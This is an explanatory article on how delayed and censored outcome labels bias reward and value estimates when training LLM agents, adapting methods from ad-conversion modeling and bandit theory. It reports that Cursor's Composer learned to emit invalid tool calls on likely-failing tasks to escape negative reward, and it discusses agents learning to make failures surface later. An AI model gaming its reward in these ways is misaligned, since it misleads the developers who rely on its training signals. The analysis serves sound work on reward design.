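# How Delayed and Censored Feedback Distorts Value Estimates in Long-Horizon Agent Training

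## How late and missing results enter the training data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or writing to customers, and reading the results. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. A program can score a math problem with a known answer within a second, but the results of many other tasks take hours, weeks or months to appear, and some never reach the developer. Feedback is delayed if it arrives late, and censored if it hasn't arrived by the time someone stops looking for it. Medical statisticians have dealt with both problems for decades, as have online advertisers, whose sales can come weeks after an ad.

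### From an action to a training update

For example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that sometimes charges customers twice, and the agent edits the code and reports that it has finished. The *outcome* is whether the double charges actually stop, regardless of whether anyone records it. The *label* is the record of the outcome that the training software receives. Someone has to choose a rule for assigning it, such as "success if nobody reopens the ticket within 14 days". Those 14 days are the *observation window*, the period in which the company follows a case before treating its label as final. The *delay* is the time between the action and the arrival of its label. If the double charges return only with the month-end billing run on day 30, the failure will already be in the training data as a success.

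In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model treated as a rule for choosing the next action. An *episode*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and the *reward* is the number that scores it, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. When nobody can score every episode, developers train a *reward model* on labels or ratings and use its scores instead. A *value estimate* predicts the reward still to come from a given point in an episode, and the *critic* is the network that learns to make these predictions. The *advantage* is how much better or worse an action or episode did than a baseline. Training makes the actions involved more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

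Two common training methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting data with the current policy and making several passes of updates over those data. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy and uses its value estimates as the baseline at each step. It also clips the objective, so that moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% worked best in the paper's tests) from its old value brings no further gain.

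Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the only reward comes at the end, every token (word fragment) in an attempt gets the same advantage. GRPO saves the memory and computation of a second large network, but its baseline cannot change during an episode. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) also stresses this limitation.

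Under GRPO, one wrong label can change the advantage of every attempt at a task. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the second success appears only after the observation window has closed, it is labeled 0. The average then falls to 0.25, the standard deviation falls to 0.43, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training now makes a working solution less likely, reinforces the other success more strongly, and penalizes the two real failures less. If both successes are late, all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to learning. PPO has a slower version of this problem because its critic learns to predict the recorded results, which carries their error into the baseline for later episodes.

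### Late within the episode, late for training, or never

A late reward does not always leave the training data incomplete. Most agent tasks give a single reward at the end of the episode, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes, and some of the tasks in *KLong* (2026) take more than 12 hours. The reward can therefore arrive long after the first action, but by then the record is complete and the label can be correct. The difficulty is working out which of hundreds of actions earned the reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the signal per step as growing sparser and noisier as tasks get longer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that GRPO trains stably on shorter interactions but often suffers a sudden collapse in reward on longer ones, and attributes this partly to spreading the final outcome evenly over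 all actions.

A *truncated episode* is one that a limit on time, steps or tokens ends before the task is over, leaving the record incomplete. *KLong*'s training truncates episodes on purpose, starting with short time limits and raising them in stages, because running every task to its end would make training infeasible. In *Handling Time Limits*, Gymnasium, a software library for building reinforcement learning environments, reserves "termination" for an ending that belongs to the task, such as success or failure, and "truncation" for a stop imposed from outside. A truncated episode may have had more reward to come, so the learning program should use a value estimate in place of the missing reward, a step known as *bootstrapping*. Older code often treated truncation as termination, in effect setting the future reward to zero.

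Another problem arises when the label arrives after the episode has ended and training has moved on. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer agent on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Feedback on a suggested edit currently arrives within an hour, so most labels arrive before the next version ships. The team expects this to change as agents work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. At one version every five hours, a bug report that took three days to arrive would concern a model fourteen versions old.

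The developer can hold the episode back until its label arrives, but then trains on the behavior of an outdated model, which Cursor tries to avoid. Alternatively, the developer can label the episode now. If the developer enters "did not succeed" and the task succeeds later, that label is a *false negative label*, and it stays in the data unless someone corrects it.

Other labels never arrive. In medical statistics, *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three ways a patient's record can end before the event of interest: the study closes, the patient drops out of contact, or another event makes further follow-up impossible. Each has a counterpart in agent work: the ticket closes on day 14, the customer moves to another supplier, or a colleague rewrites the file before anyone can tell whether the agent's fix would have held. Such a case is *censored*, meaning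 that the outcome had not appeared when observation stopped, so only a lower limit on its delay is known.

Clark and colleagues write that the standard methods for censored data require people who drop out to be as likely to have the event later as people who remain. This condition fails when patients leave a trial because the drug is making them ill, and probably also when customers leave because the agent didn't help them.

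Developers can also cause labels to go missing, as Cursor did when training Composer. The company at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Statisticians would call the original data set truncated because the discarded cases were not even counted, which is different from an episode being cut off by a time limit. Training can therefore raise the share of missing results, and will tend to do so where a missing result scores better than a bad one.

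### Which way the record errs

It is tempting to think that late results make an agent look worse than it is. They can just as well make it look better. The direction depends on which outcomes are late and on what the label rule does with silence. Here are three made-up cases, each with 1,000 tasks:

| What the rule does with silence | True successes | What shows within the window | Recorded success rate | True success rate |
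|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 500 | 300 of the 500 successes | 30% | 50% |
| Counts it as success | 800 | 80 of the 200 failures | 92% | 80% |
| Leaves the case out | 500 | 450 of the 500 successes, 250 of the 500 failures | 64% | 50% |

It is natural to count a missing result as a failure when only successes are reported, and sales are the standard example. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) starts from advertising data in which only 35% of purchases came within the first hour. An advertiser cannot tell whether a customer who hasn't bought yet will buy later. In the table, where 60% of successes are visible within the window, 200 successful tasks are wrongly labeled as failures, and the true success rate of 0.5 is recorded as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With a longer window, the same agent would score higher without having improved.

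Customer support often works the other way round, because customers tend to report failures rather than successes. Intercom charges for each conversation that its support agent, Fin, resolves. If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, the company counts an "assumed resolution". It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, so late failures that surface there are corrected. A frustrated customer who gives up still counts as a success, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed the conversation to a human.

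Reports can separate confirmed successes from assumed ones. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists "confirmed resolved" and "assumed resolved" as different states. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) similarly separates "verified" resolutions, which have further signals of a satisfactory result, from "contained" ones, which only needed no human. In May 2026 the company began to include both in its headline automation rate and told customers that the figure might rise, but it still bills only for verified resolutions. These categories were defined for billing and reporting, but a developer who trained an agent on the combined figure would also reward failures that nobody detected. In the table's example, 20% of tasks fail, only 40% of those failures are detected, and the record shows 8% failures and 92% successes.

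Leaving out the unresolved cases looks like the careful choice, since it invents no labels. It is safe only under a condition that a little algebra makes visible. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that resolve within the window and $b$ the share of failures that do. The rate among resolved cases is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If $a = b$, the two cancel and the estimate is $p$, even when nine in ten cases are missing. If $a$ is larger, the estimate is too high. With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, it is 0.45/0.70, or 64%. This could easily happen in coding work, where easy fixes may close quickly as successes while hard ones stay open for weeks before someone abandons them. If only successes produce a signal, $b$ is zero and the estimate is 1 whatever the agent does. Vernade and colleagues make this point about methods that count a case only once its feedback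 has arrived. The average stays at 1, so it can't be used to distinguish good options from bad.

*Outcome-dependent delay*, a delay whose distribution differs between good and bad outcomes, breaks the condition $a = b$. A uniform error in the success rate might be tolerable, since training mostly depends on which behavior is better, but a delay that also differs between behaviors can reverse their ranking. Suppose there are two ways to handle a recurring fault, and silence counts as failure. Method A repairs the cause and succeeds 60% of the time, but half of its successes show only after the window has closed, so its recorded rate is 30%. Method B patches the symptom and succeeds only 40% of the time, but 90% of its successes are visible at once, so its recorded rate is 36%, higher than A's.

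This happens only when B's advantage in visibility (0.9 against 0.5, a factor of 1.8) exceeds A's advantage in quality (0.6 against 0.4, a factor of 1.5), a condition that is not hard to meet. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) describes the same reversal when the learner averages only the results that have arrived. The bias can run in opposite directions for different options, which can make the best option look worse than another.

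### When more data helps

Some of the error in a success rate is noise from which tasks happened to come up, and this shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The rest is bias, which remains however many tasks there are. With 100 tasks for each method, the difference between the recorded rates of A and B has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point gap in B's favor. A, the better method, would therefore still come out ahead in roughly one comparison out of five. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to 0.66 points and B wins practically every time.

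*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) gives a severe example of this problem from the COVID-19 pandemic. An online survey that reached about 25,000 people a week in India missed the true vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people a week missed it by 14. Yang and colleagues calculate that the larger survey was typically only as accurate as a simple random sample of two people.

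The analysis uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which writes the error as a product of three factors: the correlation between a person's answer and whether it was recorded, a term that grows with the share of people missing, and the spread of answers in the population. The third case in the table fits the formula exactly. The correlation between succeeding and being resolved is 0.44, the missing-data term is the square root of 0.3/0.7, or 0.65, and the spread is 0.5. Their product is 0.14, the gap between 64% and 50%. Running ten times as many tasks doesn't change any of these factors if the same shares go missing.

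Comparisons are sometimes more accurate than the estimates they are based on. Yang and colleagues found that the online surveys estimated changes over time, and in the United States also differences between men and women, better than the vaccination rate itself, because part of the bias cancels. The same holds for agents if the same share of each method's successes is visible. If half were visible, A would record 30% and B 20%, both far too low but in the right order. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it is partly protected from this bias, but only while the attempts' results appear equally quickly.

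A developer can bound the true success rate without knowing anything about the unresolved tasks. In the third case, 300 of the 1,000 tasks are unresolved. If all of them failed, the true success rate is 45%, and if all of them succeeded, it is 75%. Lancewicki and colleagues base a learning algorithm on these two bounds. Adding more tasks would not narrow the 30-point range, but a longer observation window would, because more of the tasks would resolve. However, if the model changes every few hours, waiting longer means the results describe an older version of it.

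## Predicting outcomes before all the labels are in

Online advertising companies have worked on late labels for more than a decade, because many advertisers pay for an ad only if someone who clicks on it then takes an agreed action, such as buying something. The industry calls this action a *conversion*. Before the web page finishes loading, the company that places the ads has to predict how likely a conversion is. Customers and campaigns change, so the company wants to train on recent clicks, but many of the resulting conversions haven't happened yet.

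The best-known data come from Criteo, a company that personalizes display ads. The 35% of conversions within the first hour, mentioned earlier, comes from the Criteo sample behind the first model of conversion delays. In the same sample, according to Vernade and colleagues, about 13% of conversions came more than two weeks after the click. Other samples of Criteo traffic look different. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports 42% within half an hour, 61% within a day and 81% within a week, with the other 19% arriving later in a 30-day window. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) measures delays from when the user first sees the ad, stops after 12 days, and finds the large majority of conversions within one day. A delay distribution thus depends partly on when measurement starts and stops. The stopping point is often a business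 decision. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) describes a system in which each advertiser picks a window between 2 hours and 90 days.

### Whether a case converts, and when

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) splits the prediction into two parts, one for whether a click will ever convert and one for how long the conversion will take. Let $x$ be everything the company knows about a case at the time of the click, such as the campaign and the user's history. The first part, $p(x)$, is the probability of an eventual conversion. The second part models the delay, for cases that will convert, as exponential with rate $\lambda(x)$. The mean delay is then $1/\lambda(x)$, and the chance that such a case has not yet converted at time $e$ after the click is $\exp(-\lambda(x)e)$.

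Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. If a conversion arrives after a delay $d$, the case had to be one that converts, and it had to take exactly that long, so it contributes

$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)d).$$

If a case is still silent after time $e$, either it will never convert or it will convert later. The two possibilities add up to

$$1-p(x)+p(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)e).$$

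For a brand-new click, $e$ is zero and this expression equals 1 whatever $p(x)$ is, so the click has no effect on the estimate. After many mean delays, the exponential term is close to zero and leaves $1-p(x)$, the contribution of an ordinary negative example. Between these extremes, the lack of an outcome counts as partial evidence of failure. With $p=0.3$, a click with no outcome after one mean delay pushes the estimate down about 55% as hard as a confirmed failure would.

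The model also gives the probability that a silent case will still convert, which is the second of the two possibilities divided by their sum:

$$\frac{p(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)e)}{1-p(x)+p(x)\exp(-\lambda(x)e)}.$$

If $p=0.3$, the mean delay is five days and a case has been silent for five days, the exponential term is 0.37 and the probability that the case will still succeed is 0.11/0.81, or about 14%. This probability was 30% at the click, and it will fall to 5.5% after ten days of silence and 2% after fifteen. A company that labels such cases as failures on day five is therefore wrong about one time in seven.

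These numbers depend on three assumptions stated in *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017): the true probability of conversion stays fixed over time, a conversion can never be undone, and only a negligible share of conversions comes after the window, which is 30 days for Criteo. All three are harder to defend for agents than for ads.

### Fitting the model

Nobody knows which silent cases will convert, so the fit has to estimate this too. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps until the fit stops improving. The expectation step uses the current estimates of $p$ and the delays to compute the probability that each silent case will still convert. The maximization step refits both parts of the model, treating a silent case with a probability of 14%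 as 0.14 of a conversion and 0.86 of a non-conversion.

Suppose 1,000 similar clicks are all five days old, 190 of them have converted, and the company knows that the mean delay before conversion is five days. Counting the other 810 as failures gives a conversion rate of 19%. If that rate were correct, each of the 810 would have a 7.9% chance of converting later, which adds 64 expected conversions and raises the estimate to 25%. Repeating the calculation with each new estimate gives 28%, then 29%, and the estimate settles at 30%.

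In a case this simple, one division gives the same answer. After one mean delay, 63% of the eventual conversions have arrived, and 19% divided by 0.63 is 30%. Safari and colleagues extend this idea to clicks of different kinds and ages. They fit an ordinary logistic regression that counts clicks with no conversion yet as failures, and they estimate the delays separately. The regression's estimates are too low, so they solve for the true probabilities that would produce those estimates when multiplied by the share of conversions expected to have arrived. They chose this method for speed, because Chapelle's likelihood is non-convex and slow to maximize.

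Real delays are often not exponential. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that conversions also follow periodic patterns and that the shape of the delay distribution varies from case to case. Their variant, NoDeF, assumes no fixed shape. It places evenly spaced points along the time axis and puts a smooth bump at each, with a height that depends on the case's features. The sum of the bumps is the hazard, the rate at which cases still waiting convert at each moment. From the hazard, the model computes the probability of still waiting after time $e$, which replaces $\exp(-\lambda(x)e)$ in the formulas above.

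Yoshikawa and Imai tested three models on Criteo data, training each on 50,000 clicks from three days. They measured log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. Across all campaigns, a model that ignored delays scored 0.357, Chapelle's exponential model 0.345 and NoDeF 0.344. On recent campaigns alone, the scores were 0.282, 0.369 and 0.258 in the same order, so Chapelle's model did worse than the one that ignored delays. However, the test counted conversions that came after the end of the test period as failures, so its labels contained some of the same errors that the delay models were meant to correct.

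### Recording every case twice

Twitter trained its ad models continuously, producing a new version every ten minutes, and found that even a five-minute delay in updates could badly hurt performance. Storing snapshots of ad views with no click yet, to fit a delay curve, would also have taken a lot of resources. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler system for predicting clicks on video ads. The system immediately enters every ad view into the training data as a negative. If the user clicks later, it enters the same view again as a positive and keeps the original negative.

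The model then learns the wrong rate, but the error is predictable. Each view produces one negative record and, with probability $p$, one positive record as well. The share of positive records is therefore

$$b=\frac{p}{1+p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If 100 views lead to 20 clicks, the data contain 120 records, 20 of them positive. The model learns a rate of 16.7%, and the formula converts this to the actual click rate, 0.167/0.833 = 20%.

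This correction works without a model of the delay, but only when traffic is steady. The ratio $b/(1-b)$ is the number of positive records divided by the number of negative ones, and the positives that arrive today belong to older views. In steady traffic, late clicks on yesterday's ads make up for the missing clicks on today's. Suppose every click came one day late and daily views doubled from 100 to 200. On the day of the jump, the data would contain 200 negatives but only 20 positives, all from the previous day's 100 views. The corrected rate would fall from 20% to 10% even though users' behavior hadn't changed. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem during sales promotions, when clicks surge and most purchases follow later.

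Ktena and colleagues compared five loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. Ordinary log loss treats the recorded labels as correct. Chapelle introduced the delayed feedback loss. *Fake negative calibration* trains with log loss and then converts each prediction $b$ to $b/(1-b)$.

*Fake negative weighting* uses importance weighting, a general method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies the loss on each record by the ratio of how common that kind of record should be to how common it is in the data. A positive gets the weight $1+p$ and a negative gets $(1-p)(1+p)$. With $p=0.2$ the weights are 1.2 and 0.96, so the 20 positives count as 24 and the 100 negatives as 96, and 24 out of 120 is 20%. The true $p$ is unknown, so the weights use the model's current prediction, and Ktena and colleagues show that the updates still push this prediction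 toward the true value. A supplement to the paper derives different weights, 1 for positives and $1-p$ for negatives, because entering the positives twice also changes the mix of cases in the data. Both pairs of weights give 20% in the example, but the original pair gives too much influence to cases with a high click rate.

The remaining loss comes from *positive-unlabeled learning*, a family of methods for data in which only some positives are labeled and every other example could be positive or negative. These methods usually assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. Late labels violate this assumption because a recent positive is less likely to have its label than an old one. In Twitter's version, each positive record trains the model in the usual way and also reverses the update from the earlier negative record.

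The table shows relative cross-entropy, the percentage by which a model's predictions improve on always predicting the average rate, so higher is better. The Criteo models trained on 15.5 million examples and the offline Twitter models on 668 million ads from four days.

| Loss function | Criteo, linear model | Twitter, linear model | Twitter, deep model | Live test, deep model | Live revenue per 1,000 requests |
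|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 17.26 | 5.48 | 7.81 | 7.68 | 100 |
| Delayed feedback | 17.32 | 10.59 | 12.11 | – | – |
| Positive-unlabeled | 15.10 | 10.65 | 13.57 | 12.27 | 137 |
| Fake negative weighting | 16.30 | 11.30 | 13.54 | 13.39 | 155 |
| Fake negative calibration | 17.29 | 12.41 | 13.58 | 13.37 | 154 |

On Criteo, log loss does as well as any other loss, but this is a weak test. The models using log loss and Chapelle's loss trained on the original records, while the models using the other three losses trained on a version with an extra negative record for every conversion. The log loss model's training data therefore probably contained few false negative labels. On Twitter's own data, every correction clearly outperformed log loss.

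The live test ran for a week, gave each model 1% of traffic and ignored advertisers' budgets. The 55% gain in revenue is very large, but the baseline model treated every new view as a failure. The supplement reports a more demanding offline comparison, in which higher scores are better. A model trained with log loss scored 8.02 with labels taken after one hour and 11.21 with labels taken after nine hours, while fake negative weighting scored 11.47 with no wait. Most of the improvement thus came from removing false negative labels, and waiting nine hours helped nearly as much as weighting. Nine hours is a long wait for an ad model but short compared with many agent tasks.

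The positive-unlabeled loss diverged after two days of live training, and its figures in the table are from before that point. A likely reason is that the loss for a positive record, $-\log f+\log(1-f)$, where $f$ is the model's prediction, falls without limit as $f$ approaches 1. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering its loss by pushing its predictions for the positives it has seen closer to 1. Ktena and colleagues had noted this risk for neural networks, but the problem did not appear in the deep model's offline results.

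### Waiting a little, then correcting the rest

Twitter's system labels every case immediately, whereas a long observation window gives accurate but old labels. Yang, Li and colleagues at the online retailer Alibaba propose a compromise called ES-DFM. The system waits briefly before assigning the first label, and adds the case again as a positive only if the conversion comes after this wait.

Suppose 20 of 100 clicks convert, 12 of them within the waiting period. The dataset first contains 12 positives and 88 negatives, and the 8 late positives are then added, for a total of 108 records. Two helper models are used to calculate the weights. One estimates the probability that a case is a late positive (8%), and the other estimates the probability that a recorded negative is a real one (80 out of 88, or 91%). Each positive gets a weight of 1.08, and each negative gets 1.08 × 0.91, or 0.98. The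 weighted share of positives is then 21.6 out of 108, or 20%. The helper models must be trained on cases with complete labels, so they use older data, for example from 30 days earlier. The method therefore assumes that cases resolve at about the same speed today as they did then.

Yang, Li and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between a model trained on labels as they arrived and a hypothetical one that knew every outcome at the time of the click. On Criteo, ES-DFM closed 36% of the gap in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random conversion above a random non-conversion, and 68% of the gap in log loss. On 9.8 billion samples from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, it closed about half the gap on both measures. The best wait before assigning a first label on Criteo was only about 15 minutes, by which time about 35% of conversions had arrived, and waiting more than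 an hour clearly hurt performance. Fresh data therefore mattered more than accurate first labels, at least when a correction followed. In a week-long live test, ES-DFM raised conversions by 0.7% and the value of sales by 1.8% compared with the best existing method. Chapelle's model did much worse than ordinary training in this setting, with a log loss of 1.26 on Criteo against 0.40, because it had trouble converging.

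DEFER, another method for continuous training, enters every case a second time once its final label is known, including real negatives and conversions that arrived promptly. This keeps the mix of cases in the data the same, whereas ES-DFM only assumes that it stays roughly the same. In the example above, there would be 200 records, 32 of them positive. The drawback is that many of the repeated records are a full window old when they are added.

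Chen and colleagues argue that the importance weights in all these methods correct for how often a record appears but take its label as correct. The model therefore still learns from a false negative as a failure, only with less weight. Their method, DEFUSE, estimates the probability that each recorded negative is false and trains on that record partly as a positive. The table shows how much each method closed the AUC gap between a model that stopped training before the test period and one that continued with true labels.

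| Method | Criteo, 30-day window | Criteo, 1-day window | Taobao, 1-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, re-enter late positives, no weights | 35% | 53% | 45% |
| Fake negative weighting | 36% | 33% | 40% |
| ES-DFM | 46% | 92% | 52% |
| DEFER | 39% | 94% | 51% |
| DEFUSE | 52% | 95% | 55% |

The unweighted method in the first row accounts for much of the gain, except on Criteo with a one-day window. With a 30-day window, no method closed much more than half the gap. Even a version of DEFUSE given the exact list of false negative records closed only 62% of it.

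AUC also measures only the order of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate, which matters for rewards. On the 30-day Criteo data, DEFER ranked cases better than the model that had stopped training, but its probabilities were worse, with a log loss of 0.480 against 0.401. A developer who used such a model to score agents would probably rank easy and hard cases about right but get the expected reward wrong.

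Companies that retrain once a day or once a week can correct the labels directly. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ULC, which trains a second model to predict whether a case that hasn't converted yet will still do so. To build the training data for this model, ULC sets an earlier cutoff, for example a week ago, and takes the cases that hadn't converted by then. Those that have converted since become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. ULC then applies the second model to the cases that haven't converted as of today. If the model predicts a 14% chance that a case will convert, the case enters training as 0.14 of a positive and 0.86 of a negative.

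This is the same split as in the expectation step of EM, but it doesn't assume a shape for the delay distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss on true labels if the second model's probabilities are right. They can't be entirely right, because a case that converts after the real deadline still counts as a negative example. On Criteo, averaged over four kinds of network, ULC closed 78% of the AUC gap between training on recorded labels and training on true ones. The best earlier method closed 48% and Chapelle's model 21%. ULC helped most on conversions with long delays, where ordinary training did worst, but its second model was worse at recognizing slow conversions than fast ones. Its AUC for telling false negative labels from real negatives fell from 0.87 for the fastest fifth of conversions to 0.78 for the slowest.

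Work published in 2026 changes what the models predict and how they divide up time. *MTL-MHOL* deals with sparse data and sorts delays into four ranges (up to 1, 4, 8 and 12 days for Criteo), chosen so that each contains enough conversions. *TWICE* treats long-horizon conversion as a problem with two clocks and two windows. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* predicts how much money a sale brings in rather than whether it happens. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* predicts net conversions, which account for returned products, and so drops the assumption that a conversion can't be undone. Agent work needs the same change, since a colleague can revert a fix weeks after accepting it.

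### From purchases to agent tasks

All the experiments above predict clicks, purchases or payments in games. To base a reward model on outcomes rather than on ratings given before the outcomes are known, a developer would have to adapt this setup to agents. A finished episode replaces the click, $x$ becomes the task together with the record of what the agent did, and the conversion becomes whatever event reveals the outcome. If only failures produce an event, such as a reopened ticket, then $p(x)$ is the probability of failure and the reward is $1-p(x)$.

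Successes and failures often both produce events, but at different speeds, so the model needs a delay curve for each. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 90% of successes and 50% of failures resolved within the window, which left 50 successes and 250 failures unresolved. The right label for each unresolved task is 50/300, or about 17%. Across all 300 unresolved tasks, these labels add 50 successes to the 450 visible ones, which gives the true total of 500. However, the developer can learn the 90% and 50% resolution rates only from tasks that someone followed to the end.

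A reward estimate that is correct on average may not help training at all. Suppose that all three zeros in the earlier GRPO group, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, stand for silent attempts. If the developer replaces each zero with 0.14, the average rises, but each reward's distance from the average shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The correction changes the update only if the reward model can predict from the attempts themselves which silent ones are more likely to succeed. In advertising, by contrast, a good estimate for a whole class of similar cases is useful on its own, because the company bids on each new case separately.

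#### "Never" and "not yet"

No amount of data can separate cases that will never succeed from cases that take longer than the longest window. Suppose a developer follows every task for 30 days and 30% succeed in that time. The true success rate $p$ could be 30%, with every success arriving within 30 days, or 60%, with half of the successes taking longer. Both produce the same records on every day of the window, because doubling $p$ and halving the share of successes that arrive by each day leaves their product unchanged. Vernade and colleagues note that only this product can be learned. They use Chapelle's model to build bandit algorithms, which choose actions while they learn.

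Chapelle's model seems to avoid this problem, but only because it assumes that delays follow an exponential curve. In the earlier example of 1,000 clicks, with a true rate of 30% and a mean delay of five days, about 118 conversions arrive in the first two and a half days and 72 in the next two and a half, or 0.61 times as many. An exponential curve keeps falling by the same factor, so the model predicts 43 in the following period, then 26, and a total of 300. The first five days of data would fit equally well with a true total of 190, if conversions stopped on day five, or of, say, 500, if a second wave arrived in the third week.

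Ad contracts usually set a window after which a sale earns no payment, so later sales don't count. A developer can set a similar window by defining success as "no reopened ticket within 30 days". The reward model can then learn this target properly, but it will never learn from a fault that appears on day 40.

#### Delays that change with the agent

An agent's choices affect how soon its failures surface, whereas an ad has little influence on how long a customer takes to buy. Suppose 30% of an agent's fixes fail, and the failures take five days to surface on average. After five days, the developer sees that 19% of tickets have reopened, divides by 0.63, the share of failures expected to surface by then, and correctly gets 30%. A new version of the agent fails just as often, but its failures take ten days to surface on average. Only 11.8% of its tickets reopen within five days, and the same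 correction gives 18.7%. The new version appears to have cut failures by more than a third, so training will favor whatever made them slower to surface.

Methods that learn delays from older data are especially prone to this error. ES-DFM can train its helper models on cases that are 30 days old. At Cursor's pace of up to one version every five hours, those cases would come from a model as many as 144 versions back. Yang, Li and colleagues tested robustness by swapping the labels of randomly chosen positives and negatives, and ES-DFM held up better than its rivals. But random swaps affect all behaviors equally, so they don't reproduce the errors from a policy that learns to fail slowly, which are all in the same direction. To notice that failures were taking longer to appear, the developer would have to follow some of the new version's tasks well past day five.

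#### Far fewer cases

Criteo's public data contain 15.9 million clicks and 3.6 million conversions, and even the small experiment by Yoshikawa and Imai used 50,000 clicks for each training run. Few developers will have that many month-long agent tasks with known outcomes.

Small samples reduce precision more than one might expect, because the model has to estimate both the success rate and the delay from the same cases. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, delays are exponential, and the developer has followed 1,000 similar tasks for exactly one mean delay. If all outcomes were known, the standard error of the estimated rate would be 1.4 percentage points. With some outcomes still missing but the delay distribution known, it would be 2.0 points. If the developer also has to estimate the mean delay, the error rises to 4.9 points, about the same as with 87 fully labeled tasks, because a low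 success rate with short delays produces early records similar to those from a high success rate with long delays. For Criteo's 15.9 million clicks, the same calculation gives an error of 0.04 points, which is small enough for advertisers to ignore.

A real reward model also has to learn how the delay varies with the task and the agent's behavior, which leaves less data for each case. If 30% of 1,000 tasks succeed and 19% of the successes take longer than a week, as in Criteo's data, only 57 tasks show what a slow success looks like. Unlike better weighting, following tasks for longer adds observed successes. After three mean delays instead of one, 95% of the successes have arrived, and the standard error with an unknown delay falls from 4.9 points to about 1.6.

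## Choosing actions while results are outstanding

The methods above estimate success rates from existing cases. A developer also has to decide what to try next, often before knowing how the last attempts turned out, and each choice determines which results arrive later. The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms, and earns a random reward. Arm $i$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu_i$ that the learner doesn't know, and its *gap* $\Delta_i$ is the best arm's mean minus $\mu_i$. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. It equals each arm's gap times the number of times the learner picked that arm, summed over all arms.

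When results arrive immediately, recognizing a worse arm takes on the order of $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls. Each pull adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the regret of a good algorithm grows like the sum of $\log T/\Delta_i$ over the worse arms. Late results add to this regret or multiply it, and in the worst case they make learning impossible.

This model measures delay in rounds. A company that handles 1,000 tasks a day and learns each result 14 days later has a delay of 14,000 rounds. If it splits those tasks evenly between two methods whose success rates differ by 10 points, it loses about 700 successes before the first result arrives.

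### Delays unrelated to the result

In the mildest case, the delay has nothing to do with the reward. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, handle it by running an ordinary bandit algorithm behind a set of queues, one for each arm. Each result goes into its arm's queue when it arrives. When the algorithm asks for an arm, the program hands it the next result from that queue. If the queue is empty, the program keeps pulling the arm until a result comes in. The algorithm therefore learns as if nothing were late, and the only extra cost comes from surplus pulls. For each arm, these can't exceed $G_i$, the largest number of its results outstanding at any one time, so

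$$\text{regret} \le \text{ordinary regret} + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

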